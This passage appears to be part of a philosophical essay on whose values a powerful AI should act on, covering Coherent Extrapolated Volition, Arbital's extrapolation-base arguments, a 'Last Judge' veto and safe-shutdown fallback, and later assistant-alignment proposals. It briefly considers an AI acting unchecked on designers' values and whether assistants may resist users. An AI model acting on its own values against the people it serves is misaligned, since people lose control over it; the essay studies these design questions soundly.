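Suppose the third party in the forest example hears that the two people object to clearing the trees, and adds a payment that raises each person's welfare after clearing from 6 to 8. The third party has made a generous offer by its own measure. If the two are furious, it can count their anger only as a loss of welfare, say of one unit each, and raise the payment to cover it. If the larger payment makes them angrier, it will raise the payment again.

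To prevent this, an agent needs to know which exchanges people would find insulting, as well as how much they value the forest. An agent that knew only how much they value it might offer an enormous sum, but people with a sacred value object to the exchange itself. IDinsight's surveyors met the same difficulty with the aid recipients who turned down $10 million to save one more child, though those recipients were only choosing between imaginary programmes.

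This doesn't mean that people should get whatever they hold sacred. When Israelis and Palestinians hold the same land sacred, at least one side must accept less than it believes it is owed. A claim also doesn't become stronger because its supporters are more easily angered, since that would give people a reason to be angry. But when a sacred claim can't be met in full, the 2007 results suggest that acknowledging it, or giving up something comparable, may do more for peace than adding money.

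Offering money need not offend people if it doesn't buy the sacred thing. The government could, for instance, pay the Sioux for the gold that miners took and for the century and a half they have been without the use of the Black Hills, and state that the payment leaves the question of ownership open. A mining company has recently offered money in a case where it is more likely to offend. *Resolution Copper Creates $54M Trust For Ariz., NM Tribes* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company has set up a trust to pay annual funding to 11 Indigenous nations with ties to a sacred site in Arizona, which its planned mine will destroy. The nations could reasonably want the money and still oppose the mine, but they may be less willing to take it if the company can present that as consent.

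## An AI guided only by the values of designers who care about everyone

The Sioux could turn down the government's money, and they had a court to hear their claim. If designers built an AI system far more capable than people and let it act on its own, other people might be unable to refuse what it did. The designers would have to decide in advance whose values it should act on. If they cared about everyone on Earth, they might reasonably wonder why it should act on anyone's values but their own.

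### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), proposed that such an AI should act on what all of us now living would want if we knew more, could think faster, had grown up further together and were "more the people we wished we were".

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and "extrapolation" for working that out. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he understood himself better, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky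 does not count it as part of his volition.

The word "coherent" means that the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. For example, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later web page about the proposal, says that nearly everyone would want an AI to stop a paperclip maximizer from killing them, but they might never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should therefore protect their lives and leave the choice of topping to them. The majority wouldn't always prevail, because Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might block a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also suggests that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about.

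The extrapolation base is the set of people whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky includes everyone now alive. He offers CEV as a starting point, because people's extrapolated wishes might favour replacing it with something else. Arbital recommends CEV only for a project's second AI, after a simpler system with a limited task has dealt with the immediate dangers.

Yudkowsky prefers CEV to giving the AI a list of good aims, because the list would probably leave something out. He mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress but care nothing for liberty. The robots aim at welfare, at least if welfare is the absence of suffering. CEV would count people's wishes for liberty and for a forest to stand. If the two people in the forest example still wanted the forest after learning everything relevant, an AI that extrapolated their wishes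 would keep it, even though clearing it would leave each of them better off.

Summaries of CEV don't always distinguish between people's interests and what they want. A wiki entry, also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* and last edited in April 2026, describes an AI that would act "in our best interests" and explains this as doing what we want rather than what we tell it to do. If a fully informed person wanted something other than her own good, an AI that served her interests would produce different results from one that did what she wanted.

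### The case for extrapolating only the designers

People have often asked why the base should include only humans. Arbital considers adding all mammals and gives three reasons against it. First, adding them might be a mistake, and building that mistake into the AI could make it permanent. If we ought to include mammals, our own extrapolated wishes will favour including them, and the AI will then do it. Second, someone can care about an animal's welfare without wanting to carry out its extrapolated wishes. Arbital imagines the animals outvoting us and choosing a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other animals, who suffer. Third, some people may not care about animals, so it seems fairer for those who do to use some of their own influence over the AI to protect them.

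Arbital considers this point about fairness particularly important, because without it the designers could use the same reasoning to leave out the rest of humanity. They could argue that including everyone else might be wrong by their own standards. Starting with only their own extrapolated wishes would avoid a permanent mistake in that case, and they would lose nothing if including everyone is right, because those wishes would then lead the AI to do so. They could still care about everybody's welfare while refusing to carry out other people's wishes before finding out whether these contain what Arbital calls "some spectacular horror".

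The argument depends on keeping options open, so it applies even if the designers are unselfish and don't think they are wiser than other people. A small group that extrapolates only its own wishes can later include everyone. After that, the group can't easily remove people whose wishes turn out to be terrible, since those people will help decide whether they stay. Yudkowsky reasons similarly about giving each person an AI that carries out only that person's wishes. He argues that humanity could move from a shared decision to separate ones but not back, so it should start with the shared one.

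The utilitarian essay *CEV* reaches a conclusion much like the designers'. It favours a reasonable extrapolation of the writer's own values and opposes extrapolating humanity's, because the two sets of values differ. Its examples include people who want to spread life through the universe however much suffering this causes, and people who want to preserve nature. The writer therefore doesn't suspect other people of wanting only power or cruelty, and some of the wishes the essay objects to are close to the ones in the forest example.

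### Fairness, conflict and the designers' own mistakes

Yudkowsky replies mainly that this would be unfair, describing the programmers as "ordinary shmucks" who have done nothing to deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Arbital gives the example of a designer who thinks volcano lairs are splendid and has the AI give one to everybody. She isn't being selfish, but she mistreats people who don't want one. When a questioner suggested relying on a few people with an unusually good vision of the future, Yudkowsky answered that programmers who wrote in their own test for wisdom and used it to pick leaders would be "taking over the world by proxy".

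The designers can reply that if fairness matters, their extrapolated selves will be fair. That may be true, but everyone else would then have a say only because the designers turned out to want it. An absolute monarch could likewise promise to share power if he came to think it right, and his subjects could reasonably want more than that promise.

There is also a practical reason to include other people. If whoever builds the AI first decides the future, everyone has a reason to rush or to fight over who builds it. Arbital compares this to two scientists disagreeing about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, but both might accept one that weighed the evidence properly and reached its own answer. Similarly, Alice and Bob can't easily persuade anyone else to prefer Alice's extrapolated wishes to Bob's, so they may settle on extrapolating everybody's.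 One participant in the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* likewise sees the benefits of cooperation as a reason to consider more people than oneself when designing an AI, even before considering whether people want an equal future.

This reason applies only to people who could cause trouble if the designers left them out. Arbital justifies excluding animals and the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, on the grounds that they can't withdraw their support. But it includes babies and tribes that have never heard of AI, even though they can't object either. Its main reason is that ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems unfair, especially since they will live in the future the AI creates.

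A commenter below the Arbital page argues that if the aim is to avoid conflict, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to defect. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every AI researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to object. The commenter also lists rival schemes. Someone rich could propose weights that match people's present influence, someone old-fashioned could propose equal weights for every human who has ever lived, and a mother of many children could propose counting future generations. None of these is so obviously the natural choice that nobody could argue for another. The best reason for equal weights is fairness, and I think the commenter is right that the wish to avoid conflict doesn't by itself support them.

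Some defenders of CEV might think it matters less whose wishes the AI starts from. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* describes a group of AI researchers who say it shouldn't matter who does the job as long as it's done properly, because any good process should reach much the same result. If they're right, the designers give up nothing by including everyone. If they're wrong, the starting point affects the result, and the people left out have good reason to mind.

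Yudkowsky's last reply is that the designers may be wrong in ways they can't see. He asks readers to imagine that al-Qaeda's programmers are about to build the first such AI. They have solved the technical problems, and they are cautious and nice by their own standards. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. They can't tell him to implement the Qur'an, since he wouldn't. They could tell him not to trust his present opinions and to extrapolate the volition of everyone in the world, and they conclude that they should follow this advice themselves.

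Extrapolation may not correct the designers' mistakes, even if they say it would, because someone who starts with bad enough values may still have bad values after learning every fact. If extrapolation reliably corrected everyone's mistakes, it would be safe to extrapolate only al-Qaeda's programmers, and few outsiders would agree to that. Including more people at least prevents one group's uncorrected mistakes from deciding everything, although it also brings in other people's mistakes.

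The designers still have to make choices. The essay *CEV* objects that wherever they draw the line around the base, they put their own values into the process, and that they must also choose among an enormous number of ways to extrapolate. Yudkowsky agrees that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". People still disagree about where to draw the line. In the discussion of *Moral Alignment*, one participant worries that an impartial AI might care too much about shrimp, and says that the point is for humans not to be killed, which impartial morality doesn't guarantee. Another replies that partial morality guarantees nothing either. Others defend choosing living humans on grounds of power, because humans are the natural coalition that can still control what AI systems care about. Like the argument about conflict, this defence is more about who must agree to the plan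 than about who deserves a say.

### Two ways of caring about ten people

So far the designers have claimed to care about everyone, and nobody has asked what they care about on other people's behalf. A little algebra shows why it matters. Suppose each person ranks outcomes by

*V* = *w* + *g*,

where *w* is her own welfare and *g* measures how far the outcome satisfies her values about the world. Now suppose an AI could bring about a change that raises *w* by 1 for each of ten people and lowers *g* by 3. They get easier lives, perhaps, and lose something they would have given up more than that to keep. By her own ranking, each of the ten is down 2, and all of them oppose the change.

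The designer isn't affected herself, but she cares about each of the ten with a weight of *a*. If she adds *a* × *w* for each of them, the change scores +10*a*, and she favours it. If she adds *a* × *V*, it scores −20*a*, and she opposes it. With *a* at 0.1, the scores are +1 and −2. If she counts only people's welfare, a larger *a* makes her more strongly in favour of a change that none of them wants.

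Even if she shared their values, she could get the wrong answer if there were enough other people. Suppose she loves the forest as much as they do, so that clearing it gives her a net loss of 2 as well. If she gives the ten others' welfare a weight of 0.1, clearing scores +1 for their welfare and −2 for her own loss, so she keeps the forest. But if there are 100 others who feel as the ten did, clearing scores +10 for their welfare and still −2 for her loss, so she clears it. This happens because she counts the small welfare benefit to each of the 100 people but only her own love of the forest. An AI acting on her values for the whole world would be counting the welfare of billions of people.

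This weakens the claim that the designers' extrapolated wishes will include everyone if including them is right. A designer who adds *a* × *w* already thinks that she includes everyone. She may know every fact about the ten people, including exactly how much they will mind. To reach the other answer, she would have to come to believe that what they want matters as well as how their lives go, and she may not. Carlsmith has thought carefully about the choice and found serious problems with both options. In Arbital's argument for the designers, they could care about other people's *welfare* without extrapolating those people's wishes, and in this example they go wrong by doing that.

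Adding *a* × *V* isn't enough either if the weights are unequal. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* models people as giving constant weights to one another, and notes that someone might set these by family relationship, friendship, physical distance or how similar another mind is to her own. Suppose the designer gives a weight of 0.2 to five people who resemble her and 0.05 to the other five. A change that raises *V* by 1 for each of the first five and lowers it by 3 for each of the others scores 1 − 0.75, or +0.25, so she supports it, although the unweighted gains total 5 and the losses 15. She cares about everyone and about all that they value, but the second five would still be right to want a say of their own.

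### When people care about each other's rankings

The ten people cared about the world but not, so far, about one another's *V*. If they did, there would be a circle, because my ranking would depend on yours and yours on mine. For two people with equal concern, let *g* leave out what each wants for the other, and add that separately:

*V*₁ = *w*₁ + *g*₁ + *aV*₂

*V*₂ = *w*₂ + *g*₂ + *aV*₁

Substituting the second line into the first puts *a*²*V*₁ on the right-hand side. Moving it to the left and dividing gives

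*V*₁ = (*w*₁ + *g*₁ + *a*(*w*₂ + *g*₂)) / (1 − *a*²).

The circularity causes no problem as long as *a* is at least 0 and below 1. Suppose two people each gain 1 in *w* and lose 3 in *g* if a forest is lost, and *a* is 0.5. Each has a direct loss of 2, and the formula gives each a *V* of −3 / 0.75, or −4. This is consistent, because half of the other person's −4 is −2, and subtracting the direct loss of 2 gives −4. Their concern for each other doubles the loss but doesn't change its sign.

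The denominator is the same for every outcome, so a person's preferences depend only on the numerator, which is her own *w* + *g* plus *a* times the other person's. If a change raises her *w* + *g* by 4 and lowers his by 6, she will favour it if *a* is below two-thirds and oppose it if *a* is higher.

At *a* = 1 the formula is undefined because it divides by zero. Above 1 its results make no sense. If *a* is 2, for example, the two people losing their forest each have a *V* of +2. That satisfies the equations, but it means both people gain from losing their forest.

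In a larger group the limit is much lower. If *n* people all care equally about each other's *V*, then *a*(*n* − 1) must be less than 1. For the designer and her ten people, the weight must be below 0.1, so the figure used earlier would be too high if everyone cared about the others as much as she does. For eight billion people, the weight must be below about one in eight billion. People may still love one another more than this, so an AI shouldn't represent their love by feeding everyone's complete ranking back into everyone else's.

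The designer can avoid the circle by counting each person's *w* and *g* once and leaving out what people want for one another. As with Dworkin's official, this changes nothing if everyone is cared about equally, but otherwise it protects people whom few others care about. She keeps the forest in either case, because people's love of it is part of *g* and isn't concern for another person.

### Why abundance would not end the conflict

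The commenter on Arbital's page agrees with some optimists that a very capable AI would create so much wealth that nobody would need to argue about whose wishes count, as far as people only want to be happy and lead ordinary lives. But many people also have preferences about the world beyond their own lives, and these are almost bound to conflict because acting on any of them takes resources. The commenter adds that, for someone who adds up what everybody wants, these preferences are the ones that really matter.

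Growth in resources might not help, as a made-up example shows. Suppose ten people share 1,000 units of resources, and each needs 10 units to live as well as possible. Their own lives take up 100 units, which leaves 900, or 90% of the total, for whatever else they value. If the total grows to a million, their lives still take 100 units, and 99.99% is left. Suppose one of them wants the rest kept as wilderness and another wants to fill it with happy people. Both are as well off as they can be, but they now disagree about how to use 999,900 units instead of 900.

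In *V* = *w* + *g*, this means that *w* levels off and *g* may not. An AI that aimed only at the welfare of the ten would then have little reason to use the other 999,900 units in one way and not another, so most of the future would depend on a part of people's values that it ignores. (If it also aimed at the welfare of people who might exist, it would have a reason, and would side with the one who wants to fill the wilderness.)

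I think the commenter overstates how much these values must conflict. Two people who want the same forest to stand don't need more forest than one person does. Many values about the world also take fairly few resources to satisfy. Protecting one species or a particular shrine would take a tiny part of what an advanced civilization could spare. Abundance would settle many such disputes, but not those between people whose conflicting values apply everywhere. If one person wants there to be no suffering anywhere and another wants wild nature left alone on every planet, no amount of wealth can satisfy both, since wild animals suffer. The same is true of two groups that each want the whole world to keep a different faith they consider the right one.

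Extrapolation might reduce the disagreement by removing factual mistakes. Yudkowsky also hopes that kind wishes will reinforce each other while hostile ones cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so they wanted similar things. Hostile wishes cancel out when both sides hate each other equally, but this doesn't protect a group that many people dislike and that wishes nobody harm.

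### A selfish majority

Counting everyone's values means counting some very bad ones. Yudkowsky raised this problem himself in 2004, imagining that only 20% of people turn out to care about being nice once the AI has extrapolated their wishes. The other 80% wouldn't vote for anything that hurt themselves, but they might approve a rule that anyone with computing power may do whatever they like with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. The only voters who would lose by this rule are the people who care about fairness.

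Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem. In its version, 90% of people would choose a world in which they have rights but may own artificial people as slaves, and they would want this strongly enough to outweigh the minority's objection. Since CEV extrapolates only people alive now, the slaves' own wishes wouldn't count, and they would have to rely on the 10% who care what happens to them.

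The case for using only the designers' values is strongest here. Designers who cared about everyone's welfare, including artificial people's, would forbid the slavery without asking the majority. The majority couldn't easily call this unfair, since it wants power over beings who have no say.

In 2004, Yudkowsky would not let the programmers write in a rule to prevent this. He thought that if they changed CEV to make sure it came out right, they might as well give it up. When a questioner suggested that some rights should hold whatever the majority wants, he said that if he wrote down ten such rights, he would get at least three wrong. He did allow the programmers to appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, and to shut the AI down before it took control. If the first attempt failed, he thought they might fairly make up to three tries, but that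 going through sixteen versions to find one they liked would be cheating.

Arbital proposes a more elaborate check. The AI first works out what everybody's extrapolated wishes would lead to. It then extrapolates whether the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, would accept or reject that result, which they cannot amend. If they would reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone's wishes again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject this fallback too, the AI shuts down safely.

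The contributors must not reject the first result merely because they would prefer the fallback, so the AI is supposed to remove such strategic thoughts and ask only whether the result is too horrible to allow. Arbital defends the fallback as a kind of poetic justice, because a person who thinks it's fine to act alone, without regard for others, can't fairly complain if others do the same and leave that part of him out.

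This seems a reasonable compromise between trusting everyone and trusting only the designers. The contributors can choose only among three outcomes, so they can prevent a disaster but can't impose their own tastes on the future. They still have a power that nobody else has, and a major funder may have more of it than other contributors, because their votes depend on how much they contributed. Contributors who are no nicer than the majority would also approve the slavery.

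The fallback rule keeps some people one might expect it to exclude. A designer who cared about everyone's welfare but would extrapolate only herself doesn't seem to count as ignoring others, so the rule would still include her willingness to clear forests that everyone loves. More worryingly, someone who hated other people might study their wishes closely to frustrate them. Arbital presumably means to exclude him, but a rule that removed only people who take no interest in others' wishes would not.

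### A hostile one per cent

Arbital's page suggested combining people's wishes through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates for different views bargain with one another. A delegate can use most of her influence on the issue she cares about most, so a minority that strongly opposed cruelty to animals could prevent it, provided most other people didn't care much either way.

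Any negotiation depends on what happens if the parties don't agree. In Bostrom's original version, each delegate would then have a random chance of becoming dictator. In a note he added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with seeing how dangerous this is. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to make everyone else's life as bad as possible. Suppose also that it is easier to do harm than good, so that a dictator from this group would make things 100 times as bad for the others as a dictator from among the 99% would make them good. If a good outcome is worth 1 to each of the others, and an empty but harmless one is worth 0, failing to agree has an expected value for them of

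0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

Everyone else would do better to accept any offer worth more than −0.01. The hostile minority can therefore demand all the resources in the universe, promise in return not to harm them, and expect them to agree. It doesn't have to bluff, because it would rather do the harm.

More generally, if a fraction *p* of people are hostile and can do *k* times as much harm as the others can do good, failing to agree has a value of 1 − *p*(1 + *k*). With *k* at 100, the value becomes negative when *p* is more than 1 in 101. If *k* were a million, about 8,000 hostile people in a world of eight billion would be enough to make it negative. If only 0.5% of people are hostile and *k* is 100, the value stays positive at 0.495, but the hostile group can still take about half of what the others would otherwise have had.

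Yudkowsky accepted the objection. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably notice the problem wasn't smart enough to implement CEV, and that this might include him.

One obvious answer is to discount hostile values, as Harsanyi did when he excluded sadism and malice. The AI removes the threat in this example if it gives these values no weight and also leaves them out of the lottery for dictator. It has to do both, because if it ignored the minority's hatred when adding up wishes but still gave each of its members a chance to rule, the others would be just as afraid of a failure to agree.

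A partial discount gives less protection. If the AI cut the minority's chance of ruling from 1% to 0.1%, the value of failing to agree would rise to 0.999 − 0.1, or 0.899. But if the minority could do 1,000 times as much harm as others could do good, the value would be 0.999 − 1.00, which is negative again. Chang found the same difficulty with discounting the pleasure of bigots.

Excluding all hostile values still wouldn't exclude everyone who could do this kind of damage. Yudkowsky's note also covers people whose wishes happen to produce what others most want to avoid. The utilitarian critic of CEV feared people who would spread life everywhere, whatever suffering it involved. Such people may bear no one any malice, but to someone who cares above all about preventing suffering, one of them as dictator might be 100 times as bad as a good dictator would be good. If the AI excluded these people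 too, it would be judging which values are acceptable by somebody's standard, presumably the designers'.

It seems better to change what happens when people fail to agree. The AI could give everyone a modest share of resources and protect them from one another. The hostile minority could then refuse to cooperate but couldn't threaten disaster by doing so, and the 99% would have no reason to give it control of the future. The AI could do this without deciding whose values are hateful, and it could still count the minority's other wishes. Yudkowsky's earlier suggestion to require less agreement for preventing something than for causing it would also help, since 99% of people would object to the minority's plans. But someone could still use their share to create new people and torment them, so the protection would have to cover those people as well.

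## How recent AI proposals treat people's values about the world

The last section considered an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, but most recent writing on AI and human values is about assistants that give advice and carry out tasks for individual users. Suppose a woman has saved £40,000 and asks such an assistant what to do with it. She could retire a year early, but she is also drawn to four causes: a fund that reopens wrongful convictions, the repair of a shrine, a marsh she will never visit, and famine relief abroad. The assistant might aim to help her flourish, to satisfy her preferences, or to act on her reasons as a good assistant would. It would treat her four causes differently depending on which aim it had.

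### Aiming at flourishing

AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend or value, has mostly focused on preventing harm. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes building systems that stay safe and also actively support "human and ecological flourishing", because a system can pass every safety test and still flatter its users. The paper is by a group from universities and AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

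Laukkonen and colleagues sort accounts of well-being into four families: pleasure, getting what one wants, a list of goods, and perfectionism, which holds that a good life consists in exercising human excellences such as courage and compassion. They decline to choose among them because they expect all four to support one another. In their view, virtue helps a person reach meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and then happiness.

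That is often true, but perhaps not of the woman with the savings. If she pays for the marsh, she works for another year. A hedonist would advise against it unless giving pleased her a great deal. A perfectionist might approve because generosity is a virtue, whatever happened to the marsh. The desire theory would also support paying, since the paper's version counts a person's goals even when they aren't about her own life. That makes it the inclusive account, with its difficulty about self-sacrifice. An assistant that has to balance all four accounts needs a way to decide when they disagree, and "recognising" them all doesn't provide one.

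Each of her causes can still be included, though often in a slightly different form than she had in mind. Starving strangers count because their lives can flourish, and the paper warns against serving rich, well-connected populations at the expense of others. The marsh counts because Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to weigh human prosperity against the lives of animals and the conservation of ecosystems. Religious traditions contribute ideas of a good life, and the paper suggests testing for adherence to particular religious values, among other things. Justice appears mainly as a fair distribution of benefits between groups and countries.

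But if the shrine stands in a deserted valley, or the wrongly convicted man died long ago and left no family, repairing the shrine or clearing his name may do nothing for anyone's flourishing. The paper's account of flourishing has no separate place for the value people place on such acts.

The proposed measurements have the same gap, because they are about what Laukkonen and colleagues call "the user's state of being". Researchers would follow people over time and record their mood, loneliness, skills and resilience. For quicker results, they would ask users whether they feel more autonomous, more competent and closer to other people. Someone who gave up a year of retirement for a marsh might do worse on several of these measures and still be glad she did it. She would do better on another suggested measure, whether a user moves from impulsive desires to considered ones.

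The woman's best protection is that Laukkonen and colleagues want flourishing to be "user-authored". Users and communities would decide what a system pursues, and someone who wanted a system that simply followed instructions could have one. The woman could then tell the assistant that the marsh matters to her. But the assistant would then consider the marsh because she has authority over what the assistant does, and the theory of flourishing would add little. Laukkonen and colleagues also leave open when an assistant may resist a user's request for the sake of her long-term good.

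Laukkonen and colleagues don't expect people to agree about the good life, even after reflection, which is one way their proposal differs from coherent extrapolated volition. They suggest starting from values that recur in many cultures, such as safety, relationships and the ability to make sense of one's life, while admitting that some traditions rank even these below stability or authority. Beyond that, they want many institutions and communities to adapt AI systems for themselves. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to follow core socialist values. But local control doesn't settle disagreements within a community. If a village sets up its assistant to honour its shrine, the assistant may serve a villager badly when he thinks the shrine's money should go to famine relief. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that designers can't avoid taking a side where values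 are fundamentally opposed.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Some of these ideas already guide Anthropic's AI model, Claude, through a constitution issued in January 2026. Laukkonen and colleagues describe it as a document of about eighty pages that relies more on reasoning about ethics than on prohibitions. Under it, Claude should help people on their own terms as a strong default, and also give weight to their long-term well-being. On pluralism, Claude should act, where feasible, in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, and be wary of flattening the differences between them.

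Helping the woman on her own terms means helping her with all four causes, since her terms include the marsh and the shrine. Concern for her well-being could be a reason to discourage her from giving. An assistant could usually follow both instructions, roughly as a good friend would, by pointing out that she would be giving up a year of retirement and then helping her give the money if she still wanted to. The instructions are harder to combine if she plans to give away money she will need for food, which was also the hard case for Scanlon and Sobel.

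### Counting preferences

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences. It is initially uncertain what these are and learns about them from what people do. Russell means preferences about the whole future, covering anything a person might care about. A person's causes therefore count directly, and nobody has to show that they are part of that person's flourishing.

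Learning from behaviour may still put people's values about the world at a disadvantage. Someone who buys coffee every morning gives plenty of evidence that she values coffee, but she may care about a marsh for thirty years without once having a chance to act on it. Even with the right definition of her preferences, a machine could underestimate how much she cares about the marsh unless it asked her.

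Russell makes an exception for ill will. He represents a person as caring about her own well-being plus some fraction of other people's. If she wants someone to suffer, that fraction is negative, and he would have the machine treat it as zero. This is close to Harsanyi's filter and has the same limitation, since in Dworkin's medicine case it would still count the preferences of people who merely cared more about white patients.

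*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) names Russell among those who aim at "self-regarding" preferences, which doesn't seem to fit his broad definition of preferences. But it usefully distinguishes welfare preferences, which are about one's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which include one's moral and social concerns. Writers on AI don't always say which kind they mean, and the best-known argument for adding up preferences works with either kind.

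That argument is a theorem of Harsanyi's. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does the AI. Then the AI's ranking must be a weighted sum of theirs:

*U* = *k*₁*U*₁ + *k*₂*U*₂ + … + *k*ₙ*U*ₙ,

where each *k* is a fixed weight for one person.

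In the example of the two people and the forest, if *U*₁ and *U*₂ stand for welfare, clearing the forest scores 6*k*₁ + 6*k*₂ and keeping it scores 5*k*₁ + 5*k*₂, so the AI clears it for any positive weights *k*₁ and *k*₂. If *U*₁ and *U*₂ stand for all-things-considered preferences, the AI keeps the forest, also for any positive weights, because both people prefer to keep it. The theorem doesn't determine which to use, and in this case the result depends only on that choice.

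The way developers collect data may determine whether they account for people's values about the world. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Tan and colleagues imagine a case in which developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. If the developers had asked whether such a model should exist, taking the law and the writers' claims into account, many of the same people might have said no. The choice of question can therefore exclude a concern for justice before anyone combines the answers.

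### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a large online experiment that asked people what should happen to others. It showed visitors a driverless car about to crash and asked whom the car should spare. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* on about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare people of higher social status, for example an executive over a homeless person. Participants had chosen to take part and were disproportionately young men, so the results don't represent the world's population.

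Another group, led by Ritesh Noothigattu, tried to turn the votes into a decision rule. They used about 18 million of the answers to model each of 1.3 million voters. They then combined the models so that a computer could predict how the voters would decide a new case and choose accordingly. They offered the rule as a demonstration, not for use in cars.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled that a car in an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission accepted that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

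The commission seems right about this, for much the same reason that Dworkin gave. If a car swerved towards a homeless man because most voters valued him less, he would lose his protection because of other people's opinion of him. Sparing the greater number doesn't depend on such an opinion. Age is a harder case, because someone can point out that an old person loses fewer years of life without looking down on the old. But an argument about years of life should be judged on its merits, not by 40 million clicks.

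Kazuhiro Takemoto (2024) later put the same dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Their choices broadly matched people's, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 clearly differed in some cases. The models' preferences were often more extreme than people's. All four models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they suggest that a model can learn a ranking of lives even if its developers never held a vote.

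### What people ask for in their own words

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed short answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers to an open-ended question about how an AI model should behave. Of these workers, 49% asked for truthfulness. About 12% mentioned equality or social justice, mostly meaning that the AI itself should be fair and not discriminate. Eleven people mentioned protecting the environment, five mentioned religious devotion, and none asked for a beautiful world.

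People who didn't mention nature or religion may still care about them, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn against treating an omission as a rejection. The question was about how an AI should behave, and the woman who loves the marsh would probably have asked for accurate answers too. Replies also averaged only 40 words. The percentages are approximate, since two people who sorted the same sample of replies agreed only moderately.

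The replies are more informative about how an assistant should treat the values its users already have. About 18% of respondents opposed AI that was biased or tried to influence people, often because they wanted to make up their own minds. They might well object to an assistant that pressed its designers' idea of flourishing on them or campaigned to protect marshes, but they would have less reason to object to one that helped users with their own causes.

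Among respondents who wanted truth, some wanted facts backed by expert consensus, and others wanted to be told things even if they were unpopular or politically incorrect. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from the same project and found 12 replies that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most errors. Developers usually ask people to compare answers in pairs. These comparisons record which answer a person picked, but not why, or whether the person was thinking of themselves or of the public good.

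### Reasons and roles

Tan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong starting point because people construct them from judgments based on several standards, such as beauty or fairness. On their model, a person first judges the options by these standards, then weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, and only then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to call either option better without thinking them equally good.

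The woman may be in this position with the shrine and the famine. A system that gave each cause a single score would rank one above the other or rate them equal. Tan and colleagues would prefer an assistant that recognises a hard choice, helps her make it with good information, and doesn't pretend to know the answer.

They therefore propose to align AI with the standards that suit its role. On this view, a personal assistant should not assume that it knows what the user wants, and it should attend to the values behind her requests, which can take priority over the requests. It should also respect other people, so it might refuse to help a user harm someone. This gives strangers and justice some protection whether or not the user cares about them. Other roles could have other standards, just as a friend might help Scanlon's monument builder with his stone when a welfare office would not.

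Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate the standards for each role. They accept that some people may have more say than others on some questions. Writers might have a veto over the copying of their work. Developers judging which outputs are harmful might give most weight to the people who would be harmed. For driverless cars, giving most weight to those harmed would mean that old and homeless pedestrians had a strong say about rules that made them easier to sacrifice. It would do less for a marsh, which would be represented only if people cared enough to speak for it.

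### What a thick model records

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend this approach to companies, markets and governments. They worry that values get lost in passing between institutions. For example, a user wants meaningful connection with other people, but the recommendation software records this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. They argue that all these institutions need "thick" models of value.

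The term "thick" comes from philosophy, where a thick concept, such as beauty or health, both describes and evaluates a thing, while a thin concept, such as "better", only evaluates it. A ranking is also thin, and might record that the woman puts the marsh above early retirement. A thick model would also record her reasons, how this value fits with her others, what it means in her community, and whether she would endorse it on reflection or has merely given in to pressure.

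People's reasons for their rankings matter when a new option appears. Suppose two people both rank keeping a marsh above a payment of £40,000. One cares about the birds that nest there, and the other scattered her parents' ashes there. A developer now offers to build a new marsh ten miles away and move the birds. Neither ranking includes this option, but the reasons make it fairly clear that the first person would accept it and the second would not.

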